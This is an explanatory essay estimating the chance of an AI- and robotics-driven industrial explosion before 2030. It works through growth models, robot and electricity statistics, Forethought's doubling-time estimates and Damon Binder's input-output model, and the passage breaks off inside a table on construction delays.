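# The odds of an industrial explosion driven by AI and robotics before 2030

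## What an industrial explosion is and what would count as one before 2030

An industrial explosion is a period in which machines make more of themselves without human labour, and physical production grows very fast as a result. AI systems direct robots, the robots build and run factories, and the factories make more robots, along with the steel, chips and power plants that robots and factories need. Physical output then doubles in about a year or less, whereas the world economy currently takes more than twenty years to double.

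Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, brought the term "industrial explosion" into use with two papers. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) worked through the mechanics, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) placed it among the upheavals that advanced AI might bring. The term echoes an older one, "intelligence explosion", which means very fast improvement in AI, with AI doing the research. An intelligence explosion could happen inside existing data centres, but an industrial explosion requires physical construction, and Davidson and Hadshar expect it to start later and run more slowly. For an industrial explosion to happen before 2030, both the AI and the factories would have to be developed in the roughly 37 months from December 2026 to 31 December 2029.

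### Why the economy does not do this already

If a country doubled the machines in every factory but kept the same number of workers, its output would less than double, because there wouldn't be enough people to run all the new equipment. Economists often write output as Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour, A is efficiency and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. MacAskill and Moorhouse put that share at around a quarter, so doubling capital raises output by only about 19% (2^0.25 ≈ 1.19). The next doubling costs twice as much and raises output by another 19%.

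If the number of machines and the number of workers both double, output roughly doubles. Economists call this constant returns to scale, and 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* relies on it to explain the loop. A society can use its output to build more machines, but it can't quickly add adult workers, who take about twenty years to raise. If factories can build robots that do the workers' jobs, that limit goes away.

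The growth rate shows the difference. If a society reinvests a share s of its output and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, capital grows at

g = s·(Y/K) − δ.

If the number of human workers is fixed, output per unit of capital (Y/K) falls as machines accumulate, and growth slows to the rate that better technology can sustain. If workers can be manufactured too, Y/K and the growth rate g stay constant, so output grows exponentially. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which automated factories can copy themselves in two years and three-quarters of them work on copying. The stock of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years, doubling roughly every two and a half years. If the machines also improve their own designs, g rises.

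Davidson and Hadshar picture many machines, spread over a set of factories, that can collectively make every part of the whole system, so no single robot has to copy itself. The need for human operators limits growth today, but so does the small fraction of existing capital that goes into making more capital. A country could therefore grow somewhat faster just by consuming less. AI might also raise factory output a good deal by coaching human workers through cameras and earpieces, but that gain would stop once people were working about as well as people can, so on its own it isn't an industrial explosion.

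The idea is much older than the name. In the 1930s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out the core of it in a model of an economy where goods are used to make more goods, and workers appear only through the food and shelter they consume. Such an economy reaches its fastest possible steady growth rate by reinvesting everything it makes. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate, and the researcher Damon Binder has recently calculated it from US data. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson added machines that can replace workers to a standard growth model and found that growth rates rose by a factor of ten or more. Carl Shulman brought the argument to a wider audience in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, explaining how car factories might switch to making robots and how quickly the robots could then multiply. Forethought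 estimates a doubling time of about a year with today's physical technology and plentiful AI.

### Doubling times

A quantity that grows at a continuous rate g doubles in

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g.

At g = 0.7 a year, T is 0.99 years, or about one doubling a year. Official statistics give growth as a percentage from one year to the next, and for a yearly percentage r the exact formula is T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r). Dividing 0.69 by r gives nearly the same result at ordinary growth rates, but it understates the doubling time at explosive ones. At 40% a year, it gives 1.7 years, while the exact doubling time is just over two years.

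### Three thresholds

People who argue about whether an industrial explosion is near often have different events in mind. Three definitions cover most of the ground.

- **Start threshold:** somewhere, a large industrial complex makes robots and factories with almost no human labour.
- **Output threshold:** a major economy's electricity output is growing fast enough to double within two years, or about 40% a year.
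- **GDP threshold:** world GDP, adjusted for inflation, grows by 30% or more in one year.

The start threshold is the easiest to reach but the hardest to judge, because "large" and "almost no" are open to interpretation. A plant where robots assemble robots without human workers doesn't qualify if people elsewhere make the motors and bearings. Electricity use is easier to check because grid operators meter it and nearly every factory uses it. A two-year doubling is also a lenient test, since the usual definition of an industrial explosion has output doubling in about one year.

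Official figures are still far from the thresholds. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's trade body, publishes the standard count of robots. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, up 9% in a year and more than double the number seven years before. Factories installed just over 600,000 that year, and the federation expects them to install 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Adding the expected installations to the stock, with 2027 and 2028 filled in along the same trend, gives at most 7.9 million robots at the end of 2029, assuming none are scrapped. Trade bodies extrapolate, so their forecasts would miss a sudden break in the trend. Most of these robots are fixed arms that repeat a programmed motion, and there are only 152 per 10,000 manufacturing employees (IFR 2026).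 Shipments of professional service robots, which include the ones that move goods around warehouses, grew faster, by 24% to almost 250,000 in 2025.

The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts growth in world electricity demand at 3% in 2025, 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that generation rose by over 850 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025. The fastest-growing big economies are well above the average but far below 40%. Biller (2026), in *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, gives the agency's 2026 forecasts as 5.5% for China and 7% for India. Switchgear Magazine reported figures from the think tank Ember showing that China's demand grew by 503 TWh, or 5.0%, in 2025, which implies a total of around 10,600 TWh. Growth of 40% from that total would add about 4,200 TWh in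 a year, roughly five times the increase in world generation in 2025.

World GDP grew 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects it to grow 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The IMF forecasts 3.4% growth for 2027, according to Nordqvist's *IMF forecasts 3.1% growth with less room to absorb another shock* (2026).

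| Quantity | Latest yearly growth | Doubling time at that rate | Growth the threshold needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use | 9% (2025) | 8 years | none set |
| China's electricity demand | 5.5% (2026 forecast) | 13 years | about 40% |
| India's electricity demand | 7% (2026 forecast) | 10 years | about 40% |
| World real GDP | 3.1% (2026 forecast) | 23 years | 30% |

Slow growth in a national total is weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks, because a small sector that doubles every year barely changes the total at first. If an automated complex used 1% of a major economy's electricity and doubled its use yearly while all other use grew 3%, national electricity use would grow about 4% in the first year, which would not stand out. The same arithmetic shows why the three thresholds must have different odds. The complex would need a little over six years to raise national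 growth to 40%, or about two years if it doubled every six months. A complex that crossed the start threshold in 2028 could therefore easily fail to meet the output threshold by the end of 2029.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the rest of the economy would invest heavily in robots, so the stock of robots could grow faster than their own earnings would pay for. Existing factories and human builders would do much of the work at first. That could shorten the six years considerably, though the new plants would still have to be built.

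World GDP is even harder to move because it covers every country. If one economy makes a quarter of world output and the others grow 3%, that economy has to grow by about 110% in a year to bring world growth to 30%. A stricter test would be a doubling of world output in one year. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whose definition MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. If growth in 2026 and 2027 matches the IMF's figures, output would have to grow about 37% in both 2028 and 2029 to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2029. A one-year doubling before 2030 would therefore almost certainly be a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, whereas 30% growth could be reached more gradually.

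### Why real GDP can mislead

Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by weighting the growth of each product by its share of spending. When machines make a product much cheaper, its share of spending shrinks unless people buy enough more of it to offset the lower price. If manufactured goods account for 25% of spending and their output doubles in a year while everything else grows 2%, real GDP grows by 26.5%. If prices then fall until goods account for only 5% of spending, and their output doubles again while everything else grows 2%, real GDP grows by only 6.9%, even though factories added twice as many goods as the year before.

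Something like this has already happened to farming. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people did not want to eat much more as food got cheaper, so huge gains in productivity shrank American agriculture from one of the main employers in 1900 to less than 1% of GDP. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, in which the sectors that improve least come to dominate spending. New products also make growth hard to measure, because a household robot has no price in a year when nobody sold one. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Denain and Ho, 2026), an essay in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, quotes the claim that full automation could bring "really explosive growth in every intuitive sense of the term" while real GDP growth fell.

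World growth of 30% would thus be strong evidence of an industrial explosion, but slower growth would be rather weak evidence against one. Electricity use doesn't drop out of the statistics when electricity gets cheap, but it is an imperfect measure too, because more efficient machines need less of it and data centres can push it up without any robots. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* reports that data centres used 130 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, about a seventh of that year's rise in world generation.

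### The chain of conditions

Any "yes" before 2030 needs five things to go right.

1. **Capable AI arrives (A).** Roughly, this means AGI: AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost.
2. **It can control machines (B).** Planning a factory is one skill and threading a cable through a chassis is another. MacAskill and Moorhouse name control and cost as the main barriers to useful robots.
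3. **Producers build enough machines (C).** A perfect robot that exists in ten thousand copies changes little.
4. **Output compounds (D).** The machines have to make more machines, quickly, across the whole supply chain. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the lead time for new power plants and high-tech factories at one to three years before permitting delays, with Tesla's Shanghai plant, at ten months, as the extreme.
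5. **Nobody stops it (E).** Davidson and Hadshar say plainly that humans may choose not to go down this road.

On the last condition, MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a single country willing to waive its permits would soon have most of the world's industry. That may be right over decades, but it is a much weaker argument over 37 months, because the country's industry would have to double several times to overtake everyone else's.

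The probability of the whole chain is a product:

P(yes) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C) × P(E | A, B, C, D),

where P(B | A) means the probability of B if A has happened. The thresholds change what the factors mean. For the start threshold, C needs only enough machines for one complex and D needs little more than one turn of the loop. The GDP threshold needs many more machines and several turns.

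Multiplying probabilities produces small numbers quickly. Five factors of 80% give 33%, and five of 50% give 3%. Splitting an event into enough steps can therefore make almost anything look unlikely, and the usual mistake is to forget that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. If a forecaster gives capable AI a 30% chance by the deadline and dexterous robot control 20%, multiplying them gives 6%. But AI that can do most cognitive work would also be very good at training robots, so perhaps 18 of those 20 percentage points come from cases where capable AI has arrived. The chance of robot control given capable AI is then 18/30, or 60%, and the chance of both is 18%, three times the first answer.

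Correlation can also lower the odds. More impressive AI is more likely to frighten a government into intervening, so P(E | A, B, C, D) may be well below a general estimate of P(E).

The factors also depend on each other through timing. "Capable AI by the end of 2029" includes arrival any time from early 2027 to the final week of 2029. Each new plant takes one to three years, so arrival in early 2027 leaves time for one to three rounds of building, while arrival in the final week leaves time for none. P(D | A, B, C) therefore depends heavily on how a forecaster distributes the probability of arrival over the 37 months.

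## Forethought's 2025 estimate: robots that double in about a year

Davidson and Hadshar call *The Industrial Explosion* a "rough research note" and warn that they have limited confidence in its methods and conclusions. Their main result, a doubling time of about a year, assumes plentiful AI to do the thinking, but they do not estimate when such AI will exist or how likely it is. Their result is therefore relevant mainly to condition D, whether output compounds fast enough once capable machines are available.

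### Three stages

In the stage Forethought calls AI-directed human labour, AI takes over planning and supervision while people still do the physical work. It coaches individual workers, redesigns whole production processes and coordinates large crews, changing the plan as work goes on. This needs no new machinery, so it could begin as soon as the AI is good enough, although regulation and people's willingness to be monitored all day would affect the pace.

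The next stage is autonomous robot factories. Robots take over tasks one by one, leaving people the jobs where they have the largest advantage, until machines can do everything, including making more machines. The first robots would mostly be humanoid because existing equipment fits human bodies. Many of them would probably build robots, since that would be the most valuable job.

The last stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that can build almost any structure. Small things are quicker to build. Bacteria, for example, replicate faster than animals, partly because they have more surface area per unit of mass through which to absorb material.

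Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed of each stage. AI-directed labour raises physical output tenfold within a few years, robot factories then replicate about once a year, and nanotechnology eventually replicates in days or weeks.

### The one-off tenfold gain

The tenfold gain is the product of three rough factors. Individual workers become twice as productive, better organisation triples output, and the number of manual workers doubles. That makes twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to ten.

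The factor for individual workers comes from studies of how much output varies among people doing the same job, mostly manual, in the same firm. In one study, a worker one standard deviation above average produced 1.2 times the average. If output follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above average, roughly the best in 740, produces 1.6 times the average. The equivalent figure from a similar study is 1.9. For a factor of two, AI coaching would have to make the typical worker slightly better than the best in several hundred, and some of what makes that person exceptional is strength or dexterity, which advice can't supply. Output may not follow a bell curve, though. For a different calculation, Davidson and Hadshar cite a study in which workers three standard deviations up were 25 times as productive as the median. If that were true of factory work, a factor of two would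 be much too low.

For organisation, Forethought uses papers that estimate firms two standard deviations above average have 1.7 to 3.7 times average productivity. This is the largest factor and probably the least reliable. Top firms often have better machines and locations as well as better managers. They also tend to hire better workers, so multiplying the first two factors counts some of the same advantage twice.

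The final doubling assumes that people who lose office jobs to AI move into manual work. There are enough people for this, because industry, including mining and construction, employs only about a quarter of the world's workforce, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. But many displaced workers would rather live on savings or benefits, and those who switched would need machines to work with. If capital earns a quarter of income, doubling labour without adding capital raises output by only 68%.

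The gain is 2.7-fold with the low end of each range and no extra workers, and 14-fold with the high end and twice the workers. A tenfold gain is therefore optimistic on this evidence.

This stage matters for 2030 because it can begin before good robots exist. A tenfold gain over three years is growth of 115% a year. If industry makes up a quarter of world GDP and grows that fast while everything else grows 3%, world GDP grows about 31% in the first year, just enough to cross the GDP threshold without any self-replicating robots. If the tenfold gain takes five years, first-year growth is only 17%, and a 2.7-fold gain over three years produces 12%. Electricity output would be harder to raise this way, because better advice to operators can't get more power from a station already running at full capacity.

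### Two ways to calculate the first doubling

For fully automated production, Davidson and Hadshar put more weight on comparing what factories produce in a year with what the factories are worth. If $1 billion of factories makes $1 billion of new factories and machines a year, the stock can double in a year. They report that US manufacturing added $2.6 billion of value in 2022 using $5.4 billion of physical capital, which gives a doubling time of 5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years. Both figures should be in trillions, since $2.6 billion would be about 0.01% of the US economy, but the ratio is the same. The summary table in their appendix also inverts the formulas for both methods, although the worked calculations do not.

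Strictly, 2.1 years is a payback time. If new factories start producing immediately and nothing wears out, reinvesting everything gives g = 2.6 / 5.4 ≈ 0.48 a year, which is a doubling time of 1.4 years. Construction takes time, however. If each factory takes L years to build, the growth rate is the solution to

g = 0.48·e^(−gL).

A one-year construction lag raises the doubling time to 2.0 years, and a two-year lag raises it to 2.5.

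Davidson and Hadshar make only a small correction for construction time because determined builders have finished ambitious factories in under a year. Human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital, but they expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh the cost of replacing that labour. Their largest adjustment is for AI management, which they think could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Together, these adjustments reduce their estimate from two years to "roughly 1 year or less".

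The adjustment is a cautious version of the 2 × 3 gain from better workers and better-run firms. Only the gain from better-run firms clearly applies here, because the gap between average and excellent human workers is a poor guide to how productive robots will be. The $5.4 trillion also excludes the cost of the robots that would replace the workers. US manufacturing employs about 13 million people, so replacing each with a $100,000 robot would add $1.3 trillion and lengthen the payback time from 2.1 years to 2.6. Fewer robots would be needed if each worked around the clock.

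Manufacturers also buy electricity, ore and transport from other industries, which would have to expand too. According to Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Damon Binder's input-output model includes those purchases and still gives a doubling time of roughly a year.

Davidson and Hadshar's other method calculates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. They assume that robots as capable as people become available tomorrow, with unlimited AI to control them. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times the hours and be twice as productive as the average worker, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. Humanoids cost $30,000 to $150,000. At $100,000, a robot would pay for itself in five months, and the full price range gives six weeks to seven and a half months. MacAskill and Moorhouse get almost the same answer by assuming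 a job that pays $50,000 a year, a robot that works five times the hours, and running costs of $25,000 a year.

Earning the price of a robot is easier than expanding the industry that makes it. Today's price includes only a small charge for the factory, because the manufacturer spreads the cost of the building and equipment over many years. If it normally spreads the cost over ten years but the robots have to double in one, the charge is ten times as high. Suppose that the factory charge is a share φ of the $100,000 price. In thousands of dollars, the doubling time T is then the solution to

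240·T = 100·(1 − φ) + 100·φ·(10 / T).

The doubling time T is 1.1 years if φ is 20%, 1.6 years if it is 50%, and 2.0 years if it is 100%. Davidson and Hadshar get the same range of one to two years with a rougher method. They add that rushing is expensive, and that builders, who now take one to two years to build a factory, would have to finish in weeks to achieve a five-month doubling.

Forethought then shortens the estimate again, arguing that if half of a robot's construction cost pays for human cognitive work, nearly free AI would halve the doubling time to about a year or less. It gives no evidence for that share. If the true share is a quarter, a doubling time of one to two years would fall only to 9 to 18 months. Cheaper design work also wouldn't necessarily speed up construction. The $240,000 figure reflects today's wages, which would fall if millions of robots competed for the same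 jobs.

Growth would probably be faster in the real world than in the thought experiment, because people would help build the first robots and existing factories could switch to making them. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, suggests that converted factories might be making a billion humanoids a year within five years, citing the car companies that made tanks and planes in the Second World War. But a car factory that switches to robots stops making cars, so total output barely rises at first. Conversion could therefore help meet the start threshold much sooner than the output or GDP thresholds.

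Davidson and Hadshar also note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. Those industries could buy steel, glass and labour from a much larger economy, whereas a self-replicating system eventually has to expand its own suppliers.

Forethought's main text puts the first doubling at about a year, but the appendix concludes that it would take "on the order of a few years, rather than months or decades". That difference is large when only 37 months remain before 2030. About two years looks better supported than one, because the shorter figure depends on a large productivity gain from AI that nobody has yet measured in a factory.

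### How quickly growth could speed up

If robot technology stays the same, so does the growth rate. Halving the cost of making robots and other capital doubles the growth rate, because the same effort builds twice as much. An experience curve describes how an industry's costs fall as its total past production grows. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy curve for robots, so they looked at other sectors.

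| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots (ARK Invest, an investment firm) | 1 | 50% |

The entries are not all comparable, because those for agriculture, chips and the whole economy count cumulative research spending instead of units produced. The robot figure also comes without its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the robot stock would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

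If that takes n doublings and the first doubling takes T₀ years, then after k doublings the next one takes

T₀·2^(−k/n).

With T₀ = 1 and n = 3, successive doublings take 1 year, 0.79 years, 0.63 years and so on. The stock grows about fivefold in two years, compared with fourfold if technology doesn't improve. With n = 5, it grows 4.5-fold. In these cases, acceleration makes a big difference in the 2030s but little before 2030. But with n = 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula gives an infinite stock after two years, so some physical limit would have to slow growth before then.

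Cheaper robots alone would not produce this acceleration. If robots account for 20% of the cost of new capital and only their price halves, total cost falls by 10% and growth speeds up by about 11%. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories or infrastructure could slow overall growth if their costs fall more slowly as cumulative production grows.

Raw materials could also limit growth, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt it because shortages have never capped GDP growth before. A reader replied on the Alignment Forum that a shortage would be surprising during the next tenfold expansion, but not at some point in the next thousandfold. Any growth before 2030 would almost certainly fit within the first tenfold, though opening new mines could still take time.

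### Speed limits from biology

Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate the eventual maximum speed. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Some bacteria double faster, but Davidson and Hadshar want an example with a brain because the machines would have to carry out complicated behaviour.

They check whether robots could get that fast before the energy available on Earth limited their number. People had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids by then. 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10^14 robots if each used 100 watts, as a human body does. Production would have to grow a billionfold, or about 30 doublings. Extending the experience curves that far cuts the doubling time from a year to a few days on conservative assumptions and a few hours on moderate ones. On aggressive assumptions it falls to less than a second, which is a good reason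 not to trust an experience curve over 30 doublings.

Biological analogies are weak evidence about factories. A fly grows by eating complex molecules that other organisms have already made, and it only has to produce more flies. An industrial system also has to make steel, chips and power plants. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that factories, unlike flies, have to respect property rights and get planning approval.

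Flies show that physics allows a complicated object to replicate in days. They don't rule out faster replication, so it is odd that Davidson and Hadshar treat biological speeds as an upper bound. They also don't show how soon engineers could match that speed, even with superintelligence helping. Factory construction times and supplies of parts are much better evidence for the next three years, and Denain and Rivière use both in *How fast could robot production scale up?*, their study for Epoch AI.

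### Why industry would lag behind AI

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion because cognitive work is easier to automate. AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than physical production. Much of that research leaves a record in documents and on screens, but data on physical tasks is expensive to collect.

Forethought also expects an industrial explosion to move more slowly than an explosion in AI capabilities. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less. Forethought guesses that the equivalent doubling for robots takes one to four years, because Goldman Sachs reported a recent 40% annual fall in costs after earlier forecasting 15–20%. A developer that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies straight away, but a company that perfects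 a humanoid robot will need years to make millions.

The lag could be shorter if companies mass-produce robots before the AI to control them is ready, because a software update could then make those robots useful almost immediately. Davidson and Hadshar say AI might also develop advanced nanotechnology without needing an industrial explosion first, in which case their one-year estimate would be too long.

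Davidson and MacAskill returned to the subject in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, an episode of Forethought's *ForeCast* podcast released on 22 January 2026. They discussed the same three stages, the case for doubling times of a week and the limits that natural resources might set. The episode's published summary gives no date or odds.

They also argued that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. MacAskill and Moorhouse had already pointed out that software improvements are eventually limited by the supply of computer hardware, whereas an industrial system can make more hardware. If an industrial system doubles its factories and the additional AI makes them even slightly more efficient, output more than doubles. This is a reason to expect growth to keep accelerating once it starts, but it doesn't mean growth will start sooner.

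In an early 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, or between 2028 and 2030. Even the early end of that range leaves little time for construction before 2030. If robots could run the whole production loop from the start of 2028, the first complex would quadruple in size by the end of 2029 with a one-year doubling time, or double with a two-year doubling time. A complex that began with 1% of a major economy's electricity use would reach only about 4% in the faster case. If the loop started at the beginning of 2029, the complex could double once at best. That might be enough for the start threshold, but the output threshold would require much faster replication or a huge amount of construction by the rest of the economy.

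## Damon Binder's input-output model: how long the first doubling would take

Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, extends Forethought's kind of calculation from factories to the whole economy, including the mines, power stations and trucking companies that supply them. His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) calculates how fast a fully automated economy could grow with an ideal mix of industries, and then how long today's economy would take to reach that mix. Output could eventually double about once a year, but the first doubling would take at least 2.4 years from full automation, and more likely four to five.

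Binder's data come from input-output tables, government records of what every industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the tables to study how fast American industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

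### A two-industry example

Suppose a country has only two industries. One makes machines, and the other uses machines to make electricity.

| For each $1 of yearly output | Machinery | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bought each year | $0.20 | $0 |
| Machines and parts used up each year | $0.30 | $0.25 |
| Machines installed | $0.80 | $2.50 |

If the country makes $100 of machines and $20 of electricity a year, the machinery industry needs all of the electricity. Together the industries use up $30 + $5 = $35 of machines, which leaves $65 for expansion. They have $80 + $50 = $130 of machines installed, so both can grow at 65/130 = 0.5 a year and double every 1.4 years. That growth rate of 0.5 a year is the country's Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest that any mix of the two industries can sustain.

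Suppose the country also has households that use $90 of electricity a year, so that it makes $100 of electricity but only $50 of machines. The industries use up $15 + $25 = $40 of machines, which leaves $10 to add to an installed stock of $40 + $250 = $290. The economy then grows by about 3% a year with the same technology.

The country could speed up by holding household use at $90 and putting every spare machine into expansion. Each extra $1 of machinery output needs $0.80 of machines in the machinery industry and $0.50 in power stations, so machinery output m follows

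dm/dt = (0.65m − 22.5) / 1.3.

Machinery output doubles after 2.9 years. Electricity output takes 7.0 years to double, because households already use so much electricity that the machinery industry has to grow elevenfold before the total doubles. The next doubling of electricity output takes only 2.2 years. Binder finds the same pattern in the American data.

### The fastest steady growth rate

With many industries, the bookkeeping becomes

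x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x,

where x lists each industry's output, A records what industries buy from one another, D is what they need to replace worn-out capital, and B is the capital they must have installed. The Von Neumann growth rate is the value of g that balances every industry's accounts at once.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* solves these equations for 398 American industries using 2017 data, the most recent available in that detail. Binder adds a robot industry and a computing industry to replace the workers. A $30,000 robot replaces about four full-time workers because it can work nearly all the time. A server with eight AI chips, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers. The server figure depends on a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith of how much computing would match a human brain. The plausible range around that estimate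 spans a factor of 10,000.

| How much machines run | Growth rate if labour is free | Growth rate with robots and computing | Doubling time | Growth rate if both cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.33 |
| Full capacity within current shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.0 years | 0.42 |
| Near-continuously, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 0.46 |
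| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.55 years | 0.69 |

Replacing workers slows growth only slightly, because robots and data centres would make up only about 2% of the output of an economy growing at full speed. The last column is a useful guide to the first few years because it assumes robots cost $300,000. Humanoids currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Binder, because manufacturers make so few of them. Even at that price, output doubles in 1.5 years if machines run near-continuously.

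The tables of other rich countries give similar growth rates. Binder could not find reliable data for China, but he expects it could grow somewhat faster because its industries use more labour and less capital. The missing data is a significant gap because China is one of the most likely places for an industrial explosion to begin.

### Raw materials, construction and consumption

Binder then adds several things that would slow growth. The final row of this table uses a standard economic model in which people choose between consuming now and consuming more later.

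| Costs included so far | Growth rate at current machine use | Growth rate at near-continuous use | Doubling time at near-continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fuel needing twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

As miners use up the best ores, they have to process more rock for each tonne of metal. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings of the economy, and iron mines about 1.5 times. This would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02, because mining is a small part of the economy. Manufacturers could also switch materials, for example by using aluminium wire instead of copper.

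Oil is a bigger problem, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much capital, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. At the costs expected in 2030, an economy that ran entirely on electricity would grow at 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, or 0.50 with nuclear power. A reader pointed out that four hours of storage isn't nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. But these energy limits don't matter much before 2030, since there is barely time for one doubling.

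Construction lags matter more, because a factory that takes two years to build produces nothing while the rest of the economy is growing. The faster the economy grows, the more a given delay slows it. Binder treats the average delay as about half the construction time, because builders add materials throughout the project. The table uses average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. With delays of six months for equipment and two years for buildings, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 before counting depletion or consumption.

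How much people would consume is hard to predict. Binder calculates that if an economy reinvested half its output, both output and consumption would double every 20 months. He expects competition to push reinvestment higher. Two countries of equal size might each be able to grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one did so and the other reinvested only half, the first would have more than twice the other's output after two years. That argument works best once growth is under way. Before then, governments would have to persuade people to give up consumption for a boom they have not yet seen.

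### A formula for the first doubling

These growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Construction would make up 19.5% of its output, compared with 4.7% of American output today. Machinery would rise from 1.1% to 17.1%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. The United States would have to build most of those industries before it could grow at near the maximum rate.

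Binder starts with a simple model of the transition. Investors put a fraction f of GDP into a new, fully automated sector each year. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows at the rate g on top of the outside money. If the rest of the economy keeps producing a constant output Y,

dK/dt = g·K + f·Y.

Starting from nothing, the automated sector's capital after t years is

K = (f·Y/g)·(e^(gt) − 1).

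Suppose that it takes k dollars of capital to produce one dollar of output a year. The automated sector matches the old economy, and total output has doubled, when K = k·Y. Substituting this and solving for t gives

t = (1/g)·ln(1 + g·k/f).

About 13% of American GDP currently goes into buildings, equipment and housing, and Binder treats that share as a rough upper limit on f. If k is 3, which is roughly right for the United States, and g is 0.6, the formula gives 4.5 years when f is 13% and 12.5 years when f is 0.1%. Binder reports about five and twelve years.

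Because f is inside a logarithm, raising investment from 13% to 26% of GDP shortens the first doubling only from 4.5 years to 3.5. The automated sector's growth rate, g, matters more. Even if full automation arrived today, doubling output by the end of 2029 would require a g of about 1.05, well above the 0.79 that Binder calculates for machines running near-continuously.

### The model with 71 industries

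Binder's more realistic model divides the American economy into 71 industries, because the 398-industry version takes too long to solve. An imaginary planner chooses which industries to expand at each moment, while keeping everyone's consumption at its current level. Exports and imports also stay constant, so the country has to make all the additional machinery itself. The planner's final goal hardly affects the best plan, according to the turnpike theorem, an old result in economics. The quickest way to get a lot of either electricity or shoes is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries and switch to the final product near the end.

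Machinery and basic metals double within months, because the country makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Construction is somewhat slower. Utilities (mostly electricity, but also gas and water) are the slowest of the industries that rapid growth depends on, because they are already large and expanding them takes a lot of capital.

| Utilities output compared with the start | Years at current machine use | Years at near-continuous use |
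|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

If labour were free, the doubling at current machine use would take 4.1 years instead of 4.3, so cheaper robots would barely help. Running machines for longer would help far more, partly by raising output from existing plants. According to the Federal Reserve data in the model, American utilities run at 73% of capacity, so running at full capacity would raise their output by 37% without new power stations. But much of the spare capacity is there to meet peak demand on hot afternoons and cold evenings, and utilities couldn't use all of it all year.

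The 2.4-year figure also assumes that new factories and power plants start working the moment someone pays for them. Binder thinks an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years is realistic for an economy with robot builders working around the clock. This table shows how long utilities take to double at different delays and savings rates when machines run almost continuously.

| Largest share of GDP saved | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay | Time from first to second doubling, with half-year delay |
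|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years | 1.9 years |
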